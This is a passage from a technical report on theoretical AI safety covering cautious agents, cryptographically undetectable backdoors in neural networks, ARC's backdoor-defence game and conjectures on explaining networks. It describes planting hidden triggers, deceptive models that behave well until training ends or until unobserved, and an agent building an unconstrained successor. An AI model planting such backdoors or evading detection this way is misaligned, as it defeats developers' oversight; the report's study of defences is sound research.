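The guarantee also depends on the posterior. If C is the true hypothesis in the example, the action has a 90% chance of causing harm, but even a perfectly honest Predictor would report 1.17%. The cautious set was meant to cover that case. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed an efficient search for the cautious hypothesis as an open problem, and the later design does not use one.

### When no hypothesis is true

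The theorems for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the 2024 guardrail and the Golden Handcuffs agent all require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter respond by using a very large class, such as every world that a program could simulate, including random ones, which they think makes the assumption harmless. But the larger the class, the smaller the prior of each member. If the shortest program for the true world takes 1,000 bits, a prior that halves with each bit gives that world a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A real agent also can't work through hypotheses as detailed as the world it is part of, which was the flaw in Christiano's story about atoms.

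Bengio and colleagues show in their 2024 paper what can happen when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes one hypothesis about 1.5¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁷, times as probable as the other. The agent is then nearly certain of a false hypothesis. Later it becomes nearly certain of the other one, and it keeps switching between them forever. Guarding against every hypothesis above a probability cutoff doesn't help, because at most times only one is above it.

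Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for worlds that no hypothesis describes exactly. They presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a convex set 𝒞 of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent picks the policy π that maximizes

min over P in 𝒞 of the expected reward of π under P.

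A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Adding mixtures to a set never changes the minimum expected reward, because the expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under its parts.

For the coin, the set could contain every chance of heads from 40% to 60%, and the chance could vary from toss to toss. An agent that is nearly certain of the 60% hypothesis would pay 0.55 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, and would lose 0.05 on average because the coin is fair. The infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at its worst case, 0.4, so it would refuse to pay 0.55 but would pay 0.35. The set includes the fair coin, but the agent never had to single it out.

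This is the fourth standard listed at the start of this report, a guarantee on average performance under every distribution in a class. Statisticians have long studied the same idea under the name gamma-minimax, a rule that picks the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of priors. In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences that follow such a rule. Kosoy added a theory of learning, in which the agent has many such sets as hypotheses and must find out which one describes the world.

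Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies this for repeated choices among options. On each round the agent picks an option, and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from the set attached to it. Kosoy measures the agent's regret against the reward it could have guaranteed had it known the right sets from the start. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives an example of how little a hypothesis may need to specify. For one recommended action in each state, it requires only that

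E[f(s′) + r] ≥ c,

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, f gives each state a score, and c is a constant. For every other action, the set contains all distributions. If f(s′) is the reward that the agent can still be sure of from s′ onwards, then c is what it can be sure of now, and it doesn't need to know anything else about how the world works.

This approach assumes less about the truth, but the real world must still lie inside one of the sets. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a set covering 40% to 60% gives no guarantee about a bet on tails. If the set contains every possible coin, every bet loses in the worst case, so the agent never bets. The designer therefore still has to decide which possibilities to include, as with the set S in an alignment claim.

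### What caution costs

Most of these agents need too much computation to run. Cohen and Hutter call theirs tractable only for very simple classes of hypotheses and hope for approximations, and Ebtekar and Cohen's is not computable. The 2024 guardrail paper suggests training a neural network to estimate the posterior, but the network would make errors, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit them. The guardrail would then need to be accurate on the inputs that such an agent finds, which is much harder than being accurate on average. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies the computing time that infra-Bayesian agents need. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage over ordinary agents in the worst case, which is what the method optimizes.

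The other drawback is that these agents avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers any unprecedented event, including the first cure for a disease. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent also won't reach outcomes that take more skill than any mentor has. Such agents could fail to meet Christiano's requirement that safe AI stay competitive. The coin example shows that an agent can still beat its mentor by doing the mentor's better actions more often, and Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people, who often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real.

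Extreme pessimism is less promising. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which agents that always prepared for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Asking for help seems to reduce the conflict between avoiding catastrophe and earning reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows that if an algorithm can ask for help and is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe across a general model, it also earns high reward in a broad class of environments with irreversible mistakes. Avoiding catastrophe in only one environment doesn't guarantee high reward, since an agent might manage that by doing nothing.

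Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal methods can show that they are safe. They also point out that their agent might build a successor without its constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. Their theorem rules out this step only if L is large enough for the shortest program that recognises it. That program could be very long if the successor looks like ordinary software.

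## Detecting backdoors when the trigger is random

Developers often have a finished model that behaves well on every input they have tried but may behave badly on one they haven't. A *backdoor* is a hidden feature that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers, while leaving its behaviour on other inputs almost unchanged. Ordinary training does little to rule out backdoors, because current methods are good at optimizing average performance but don't give good worst-case guarantees, as Hilton (2024) points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*.

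### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The strongest guarantee would come from a test that examines any model and reports whether it has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can do this. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company may have built the model so that any application can be approved by making a tiny change that only the company knows.

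One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, anyone can check a signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a component that reads part of each application as a message and the rest as a signature, and overrules the model when the signature is valid. Someone who reads the model's weights may notice the component but can't find an input that triggers it.

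A second construction hides even the component. It concerns a simple network whose answer is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, training sets only the weights wᵢ, and the vectors gᵢ are random. The company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, but rigs the random numbers so that, for some secret vector k, every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses the sign of each term and so the answer. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices on which cryptographers base codes meant to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for another kind of network relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem.

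*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach from single-layer networks to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that backdoors can be undetectable even to an examiner with unlimited computing power, for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. The trainer knows a vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. An examiner with unlimited time could find such a vector, but honestly trained networks of this type have them too, so finding one doesn't reveal tampering.

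*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without cryptography. It studies the problem of deciding whether some fixed patch of pixels forces a chosen label whatever the rest of the image shows. For networks built from a common type of unit, the paper proves this problem complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP. Because this is a worst-case result, it leaves open whether ordinary trained networks are hard to check.

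### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies an easier task. The defender only has to judge whether the input it has just received is a trigger, rather than judge the model as a whole. This is enough if the attacker has one chance to modify the model, because the defender can still act afterwards.

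Each model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class F, such as all the functions that a network of a certain size can compute. The game goes as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and the probability that it disagrees with f on an input drawn from D must be at most ε.
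4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh input from D, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees the full description of the function it receives and can draw more inputs from D, but doesn't see the other function. It wins by accepting the original or rejecting the backdoored function, and also wins if f* breaks the rules in step 3. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method satisfies

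for all D and f, E over x* ∼ D of min over f* of P(defender wins) ≥ 1 − δ.

Guessing wins half the time. As in smoothed analysis, the adversary commits to something before chance intervenes, but here the adversary moves again afterwards.

The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ, and the rules would not distinguish the original from the backdoored version. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger, even when the trigger is random. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and each function in F answers 1 on exactly one of them. An attacker that saw the trigger x* first could choose as f the function that answers 1 on x*, and as f* one that answers 1 on some other random input. It would then have removed a backdoor instead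 of adding one. Whether the defender received f or f*, the function would answer 1 on a random input unrelated to the one the defender was given, so the defender could only guess.

In the actual game, f is chosen before the trigger x*, so f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*. The attacker must then choose the function whose single 1 is at x*. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1, with a false alarm on about one in a million clean inputs.

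### VC dimension and the unlimited defender

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. The *VC dimension* of F, used earlier as a measure of complexity, is the size of the largest set of points that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, if F consists of the functions that equal 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 outside it, then F can label two points in all four ways, because an interval can contain both points, either one alone, or neither. F cannot label three points in every way, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

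Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues proved that, if the defender has unlimited computing time, the best confidence it can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. Their proof shows that the defender can reach at least 1 − 15dε, and that the attacker can hold it to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or to 1/2 if that is larger. For intervals and ε = 0.001, the best confidence is between 97% and 99.95%.

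The attacker's side of the proof starts from d points that functions in F can label in every possible way. The distribution D gives probability ε to each point except one, and the remaining probability to that last point. The attacker labels the points of probability ε by coin toss and, if one of them becomes the trigger, flips its label. The labels are just as random after the flip, so the defender can only guess when the trigger is one of these points.

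The defender uses learning to predict f's answer on the input it received, and rejects if the function it was given answers differently. To make a prediction, it draws m − 1 inputs from D, labels them with the function it was given, and applies a learning method that errs on a new input from D with probability at most d/m. If the function is f*, some of the labels may be wrong, but taking m to be about 1/(5ε) keeps the chance of any wrong label in the sample to at most 1/5. The defender repeats this with many independent samples and takes a majority vote.

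If the function in hand is f, more than half of the votes are wrong with probability at most 2d/m, by Markov's inequality. If it is f*, a vote can go wrong in two ways. Its sample may contain a wrong label, but with enough votes this almost never affects a quarter of them. The learning method may also err on x* even with correct labels, which makes a quarter of the votes wrong with probability at most 4d/m. Averaging the cases f and f* gives a failure probability of about 3d/m, which is below 15dε. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each vote uses 200,000 samples and the defender fails at most 1.5% of the time.

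The bound of 4d/m depends on the trigger being random. Since x* is a random draw from D, like any other input, the learning method is as accurate on x* as it is on average. An attacker who chose x* could look for an input on which the method usually errs.

An appendix to the paper replaces relearning with a gentler method. The defender picks a random function h from F, with a probability proportional to

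P(h)·exp(−m·r),

where P is a prior chosen in advance and r is how often h disagrees with the function in hand. It rejects if h gives a different answer on the input. Under the heading "Beyond worst-case", Christiano and colleagues observe that the defender can measure how accurate this method is for the function it actually has. Suppose m is 100,000, ε is one in a million, and the functions picked this way disagree with the function in hand on 1% of inputs. Their inequalities then limit the chance of failure to about 1.4%, even if the method works badly for other functions in F. This resembles the learners described earlier that test an assumption on the data, though the paper doesn't make that comparison.

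### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues define a version of defendability that requires a faster method. They call F *efficiently defendable* if, for some fixed polynomial p and every δ, a method wins with probability 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), where n is the number of input bits. The method must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

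If a fast algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, whatever D is, then F is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm for its votes. The converse is false, at least if programs may consult a shared source of random answers. One counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No fast algorithm can learn them, but the attacker can't find a valid f* either, so the defender can accept everything. "Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" conjectures that functions a program can compute without the shared source would also give a counterexample.

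For general programs, the defender loses under two cryptographic assumptions. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates and can express essentially whatever a neural network can. Christiano and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which nearly all cryptography requires, and that efficient *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour, and no fast algorithm can tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour it started from. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing against circuits of polynomial size, even if f* differs from f only on the trigger.

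The attacker's f is an obfuscated function whose answers look like random bits to anyone without a secret key. After x* is drawn at random, the attacker "punctures" the key, altering it so that it still gives the right answer everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer on x*. The backdoored f* contains the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*, and it is also obfuscated.

No fast defender can tell f from f*. The argument uses an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key and the right answer for x*. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so the defender can't tell the two apart after obfuscation. It differs from f* in one stored bit, which looks random without the original key, so the defender can't tell those two apart either.

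A defender with unlimited computation would win easily, since ε is only 2⁻ⁿ here and the VC dimension of these circuits is polynomial in n. The description of f* contains enough information to find the backdoor, but no fast method can extract it. This limits the guarantees anyone can give about inspecting a model's internals. Obfuscation of this strength is still impractical, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes, so the theorem is not evidence that real models contain such backdoors.

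### Looking at how a decision tree reached its answer

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf labelled 0 or 1. For trees with at most s leaves, where s is polynomial in n, and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. The defender counts the different bits the tree reads on the given input and rejects the input if the count is so high that 2^(−count) ≤ δ/s. The guarantee requires ε < δ²/s².

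If s = 1,000 and δ = 1%, then ε is below 10⁻¹⁰ and the defender rejects any input on which the tree reads 17 bits or more. The original tree f has at most 1,000 leaves, and a random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 17 or more with probability below 10⁻⁵, so f reads 17 bits or more on at most 1% of inputs. If f reads a bits on the trigger and the backdoored tree f* reads b, a random input matches the trigger on all these bits with probability at least 2^(−(a+b)), and f and f* disagree on every input that does. Since they must disagree on fewer than one input in 10¹⁰, a + b is at least 34. With 99% probability a is at most 16, so b is at least 18 and the defender rejects the trigger.

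The paper calls a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the way a function computes its answer, as this one does. Such defences are hard to extend. For example, looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can fail to find a trigger in a logical formula. The paper describes a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every combination with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs.

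### Other limits on the attacker

Preventing the attacker from choosing the trigger is only one way to make defence possible. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses the input, while nature supplies the distribution and the correct labels. The defender tries to neutralise any backdoor without checking whether one exists.

If the correct labels are close to a linear function, the values at other points determine the value at x*. The defender can therefore query the model at random points, each distributed like ordinary data, and combine the answers. An error planted at x* has no effect, because the defender never queries x*. Averaging over inputs near x*, as in randomized smoothing, wouldn't be safe, because the attacker could corrupt all of them. The method assumes that the correct labels follow a linear, polynomial or similarly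 simple rule, but it assumes nothing about the model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which information about the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the training examples. Any training procedure that installs the rule must then learn it from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the procedure and recover the rule. If no fast algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it this way.

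Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. The argument doesn't cover the obfuscated circuits above, where the attacker writes the function directly. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which are hard to get for a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

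### Deceptive models

ARC studied backdoors because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the cooperative model as f, the deceptive one as f*, and an input that signals the end of training as the trigger. Nobody plants this backdoor, so the training process is the attacker in the analogy.

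Under this analogy, the theorem for unlimited defenders looks encouraging. If a model misbehaved on much more than one training input in d, and training used about as many examples as the model has parameters, the misbehaviour would appear repeatedly and training would remove it. Any misbehaviour that survives training should therefore be rare enough for the theorem to apply. The constants are less encouraging, because for d = 10¹¹ and 99% confidence, the proven bound needs ε below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and each vote would use about 3 × 10¹³ samples. ARC replies that learning often works far better in practice than such bounds suggest, and that the defence would benefit too.

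The theorem would apply fairly directly to a model that fails on rare, randomly chosen inputs but is otherwise sound. Relearned copies of the model would usually disagree with it on those inputs. But even a 1% false alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day for a system that handles a million inputs a day.

The assumption that the trigger is random doesn't cover a trigger chosen by an opponent, such as a password typed by the person who planted the backdoor, or one tied to the content of the input. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when its input mentions an event that happened after its training. Such an input may never occur under D, so the copies would have no data about it and the bound on their error wouldn't apply.

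ARC concedes this, and adds that copies learned from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. Other methods of finding a more "normal" version of the model could also fail if they favour simple, general strategies and deceptive reasoning is one. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might recognise the internal process by which a model concludes that training is over, but they have few examples so far.

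ARC's researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a punctured and obfuscated function. Trained networks are still usually hard to understand, but developers can observe the training process as well as the finished model. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the original key could easily find the trigger by comparing the key's answer with the circuit's. ARC therefore proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation. Another version would let the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This is closer to the case of a model that defects only when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

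## The Alignment Research Center's conjectures on explaining neural networks

ARC's main research programme aims to estimate, from a model's weights, how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so on any input people have tried. This is harder than defending against a backdoor, which only requires judging a given input.

Suppose developers have a detector that outputs 1 if a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is the detector's average output over some distribution of inputs. Developers could train the model to lower that average while also training the distribution to raise it, so that the distribution concentrates on the worst situations. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC sees two main obstacles to this plan. First, a clever model might fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem. Second,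 running the model on random inputs reveals little until developers have tried about 1/p of them, where p is the probability of catastrophe. Nobody could produce some of the dangerous inputs. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and developers would still want to train that behaviour away.

Knowing how the model works can make the probability of a rare output easier to estimate. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. Multiplying the estimated probabilities of the conditions then gives an estimate for the output. If each is one in a million, the product is 10⁻¹⁸, and a few million runs are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

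ARC doesn't expect people to understand the structure of a real network in this way. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, as long as an algorithm can use it. The programme depends on such explanations existing, and ARC has tried to state its belief that they do precisely enough for others to refute it.

### A coincidence in a circuit

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's proposal into a conjecture about circuits.

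A *reversible circuit* is a network of logic gates that each map different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit permutes the possible bit strings. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For a circuit that behaves like a random permutation, P would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that does too. The expected number of hits is 2ⁿ, and the chance of having none is about

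(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20 there are about a trillion such inputs and a million expected hits, and the chance of getting no hits is about 10^(−455,000). ARC suggests 8,000 gates for a random circuit of this size. Fewer than 10^(70,000) such circuits exist, so we should not expect even one to have property P by chance. But some do, and the simplest negates every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

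ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some such structure and that a short text can point it out. More exactly, there is a *verifier* V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit C and an *advice string* π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

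The first condition is worst-case because it covers every circuit with P, even one designed by an adversary. The second is average-case. The refutation algorithms for constraint formulas reverse this arrangement, since they never certify a false bound but may fail to give a useful one.

The verifier can also accept circuits without P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only the scrambled part matters for P. It has 2ⁿ relevant inputs, each with a 2^(−n) chance of violating P, so the expected number of violations is 1 and the chance of none is about 37%. The verifier must accept the circuits of this kind that have P by luck. The untouched bits are the only structure the advice can use, and the other circuits have them too, so the verifier must also accept those. Acceptance therefore means that a circuit's structure makes P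 believable.

### Why 99%

If the second condition covered every circuit without P, the advice strings would be short proofs of P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that every formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists don't believe NP = coNP, and neither do the researchers at ARC.

The equivalence holds because P is as hard to decide as whether a formula has a solution. Given any ordinary circuit that turns an n-bit input into a single bit, one can build a reversible circuit that runs it, leaves the last n bits unchanged if the answer is 1, and negates them if the answer is 0. An input that ends in zeros then gives an output that ends in zeros exactly when the answer is 1. The reversible circuit therefore has P exactly when the original never outputs 1.

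The verifier's task is much easier if it only has to reject 99% of random circuits, because almost all random objects look random in every simple respect. The verifier can accept a circuit if the advice points to anything odd about it that might lead to P, such as unusual proportions of the different gates. The conjecture is meant to hold for a fixed error rate, and ARC's researchers suspect the rate could even be exponentially small.

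Earlier versions of the conjecture failed. One concerned the number of triangles in random graphs and turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. Another used ordinary circuits with a one-bit output, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. This isn't surprising, because many deep random circuits compute a constant, and a verifier could also detect it without advice by trying a few random inputs. In a third version, circuits turned 2n bits into n bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Trying a few inputs can't detect this, because the output is typically all zeros for only one in 2ⁿ inputs, but deep random circuits still tend to be constant. Reversible circuits can't be constant, and researchers conjecture that random ones of moderate depth are hard to distinguish from random permutations.

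A reader of the conjecture proved that the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100%, given an extra assumption. A circuit is a mistake if it lacks P but some advice string makes V accept it. Short evidence can confirm that a circuit is a mistake, so a standard translation turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a mistake. A stricter verifier accepts C only if it is given advice that makes V accept both C and f(C). If C has P, it is not a mistake, so f(C) also has P and the stricter verifier still accepts C. If C is a mistake, f(C) lacks P, so V may reject f(C).

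The extra assumption is that each round catches at least a fixed fraction δ of the remaining mistakes. With δ = 10%, 88 rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to below one in a million. But each translation may enlarge the circuit. If each one squares the circuit's size, the exponent in the bound on the running time doubles every round, and the final verifier is still polynomial-time but with an exponent too large to be practical.

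The researcher behind this result is inclined to think the conjecture is false, and says the stronger version should make people trust the original less. According to one of ARC's researchers, many theoretical computer scientists also think the original is false. A common objection is that some facts have no reason shorter than the computation that establishes them. For example, a simple program may run for exactly 15,000 steps and then stop, and no theory explains why.

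ARC accepts that unexplained facts of this kind exist. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten should come true by luck. P is different because it is so unlikely that no circuit of the relevant size should have it by luck. ARC has also randomly sampled small reversible circuits that have P, and the reason they have it was immediately obvious from their structure. It is not yet known whether the same is true of large circuits.

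Nobody is likely to settle the conjecture soon. It is true if NP = coNP, so a disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, which would solve the most famous open problem in computer science. ARC thinks a proof is probably impossible too, since it would have to rule out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck. The conjecture matters to ARC mainly as a statement of what it believes about neural networks. Trained networks also have a property that chance would almost never produce, namely a far lower training loss than random weights give. ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture were false for a real reason.

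### Matching random sampling

Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, it guarantees only a yes-or-no check, which needs advice that somebody has to find. ARC's second conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, concerns numerical estimates. Let M_θ(x) be the output on input x of a network with weights θ, which now includes the catastrophe detector. Sampling estimates the average output by running the network on N = 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC wants an estimator G that takes about the same time, has at most that error, and is *mechanistic*.

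ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator works out the answer from the structure of the network, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that the two scores are equally common and that the numbers' scores are unrelated, so it estimates that the scores of the unchecked numbers add up to zero. It gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, which is much closer to the true average. The estimator may choose at random which numbers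 to check, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them.

Such an estimator can be badly wrong if its starting assumption is false. ARC argues that the assumption must then fail for a reason, which can go into the advice π. In its example, a simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true rate is 49%. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs is enough to detect the difference.

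Different gates may share inputs, creating correlations that the simple calculation ignored. The formula "(a and b) and (b and c)" is true for 1 in 8 inputs, but treating its two halves as independent gives 1 in 16. The advice can specify which inputs are shared. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should then include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, so the estimator can try the combinations itself. If it has time for only 512, it assumes that half of the rest output 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 for sampling with the same budget. Because of such cases, ARC conjectures only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling, though it expects much better results for networks with a lot of structure.

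This first version has a loophole. The advice could simply contain the correct average, and the estimator could copy it out. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the *context* c, and asks for the average over x for a context drawn at random after the advice is fixed. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different answers, far too many to list in the advice. The principle then reads: for every architecture there is a mechanistic G such that, for all weights θ, there is an advice string π at most a constant factor longer than θ for which, at every ε, G takes time of order 1/ε² runs of the network and

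Averaged over c, the squared error of G(θ, π, c, ε) as an estimate of the mean of M_θ(c, x) over x is at most ε² times the average over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

An adversary may pick the weights, and a helper with unlimited computing power then picks the advice. Only the context, c, is random. ARC can't ask for accuracy on every context, because c might itself describe a complicated program, and the advice, which is chosen before c, can't explain that program.

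The principle would almost imply that a mechanistic estimator can also match cleverer sampling methods. Any such method is a function of its random coin tosses, so one can treat the method as the network M and the tosses as the input x. An estimator that matches one random run of this network has an error no larger than the clever method's. The argument isn't fully rigorous, because it needs a single estimator that works however many samples the method takes.

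The accuracy condition alone is of little use for rare catastrophes. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion in every context and the budget is a million runs. An estimator that always outputs 0 meets the condition, because its squared error is 10⁻¹⁸ and the condition allows 10⁻¹⁵. The safety benefit therefore depends on the requirement that G be mechanistic, and on ARC's hope that an estimator that can match sampling for the worst possible weights will do far better for trained ones.

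### Advice written during training

Developers can't use good advice unless they can find it, and obfuscation, which hid the backdoors in the circuits with punctured keys, may make finding it hopeless once a network is trained. Winer concludes that mechanistic analysis of the finished weights would fail in the worst case, and that the explanation has to come from observing training.

ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle is meant to address this. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice, in time at most proportional to T's, and the error bound must hold on average over s as well as c. E follows the training and records each new piece of structure as it appears. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining together would take twice as long as training alone, which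 ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

The estimator has to use this advice without checking it. Suppose T tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. E has access to the search and can output the fact that the weights are unusually lucky, but no short argument could prove this to someone who saw only the weights. ARC accepts unproved advice because the accuracy guarantee covers T and E together. If G had to check the advice, ARC would allow it more time by a factor equal to the length of θ, or a billion for a network with a billion parameters.

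A guarantee that holds on average over seeds is weaker than the original one over all weights, because a small share of training runs could produce badly wrong estimates without violating the bound. This is acceptable if dangerous models arise by chance, but less so if developers keep retraining until a model passes, as in the earlier example of safety checks.

### Random problems

ARC started with problems in which everything is random, so there is no structure to explain and no advice. The first problem was to estimate the chance that a random direction in n-dimensional space lies on the positive side of all k random flat boundaries through the origin. Each boundary cuts the space in half, so a crude estimate is 2^(−k), but the boundaries are not exactly perpendicular, which shifts the true value.

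ARC's algorithm starts with the constant function 1 and processes the boundaries one at a time. It multiplies the current function by the next boundary's function, which is 1 on the positive side and 0 on the other, and then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree d. Finally, it computes the exact average of the last polynomial. The degree is the largest d for which n^d is at most the number of samples used by the sampling method it competes with, so d is 2 for n = 100 and 10,000 samples. The algorithm can discard information safely because the distribution of the remaining boundaries is known, and this distribution indicates which parts of the current function are likely to affect the final average.

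The same approach estimates how many assignments satisfy a random 3SAT formula. For both problems, ARC's methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They do less well on the permanent of a random matrix, a sum with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. When each entry is randomly +1 or −1, the terms are uncorrelated and it is easy to match sampling. For a harder kind of random matrix, whose terms are correlated, ARC's method remains further behind sampling.

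ARC has another method, based on simulating random walks, for estimating the average of a product of many functions of variables that take the values +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of those variables, and the weights are called Fourier coefficients. For example, a clause with three variables is the constant 7/8 plus seven products with weights of 1/8 or −1/8, and the signs of the weights depend on which variables have a "not". The method works when each function has only a few non-zero coefficients and their signs are random, even if an adversary chooses their sizes.

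ARC calls this *worst-case up to signs*. The adversary picks the terms and their sizes, and only the signs are random, much as in semi-random 3SAT. ARC doesn't make this comparison in its summary of the method. Refutation needs an upper bound that is always valid, while ARC accepts an estimate that is accurate on average over the signs.

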